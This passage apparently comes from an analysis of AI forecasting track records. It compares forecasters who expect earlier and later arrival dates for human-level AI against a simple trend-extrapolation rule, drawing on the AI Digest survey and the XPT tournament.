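So far, neither forecasters who expect early dates nor those who expect late ones have clearly scored better. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). In the XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk. That finding is about risk, not dates, but it is a reason to doubt that short-range skill identifies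 the best long-range forecasters.

Skilled forecasters also did not clearly improve on simple methods. The typical XPT participant failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, and there was no good evidence that the group's median beat it either. The rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. Still, if forecasters do no better than the trend, their agreement may add little information beyond the trend itself.

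All these scores come from 2021 to 2026, a period of very fast growth in computing power. If that growth slowed, the same groups could err in the other direction. They might also have learned from their mistakes, which would make their past bias a poor guide to their current one.

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI specialists 9%, although only five of the specialists answered. The result will favour the specialists by nine to one if he has, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one if he hasn't, so a negative result after four more years would give almost no evidence about which group is more accurate.
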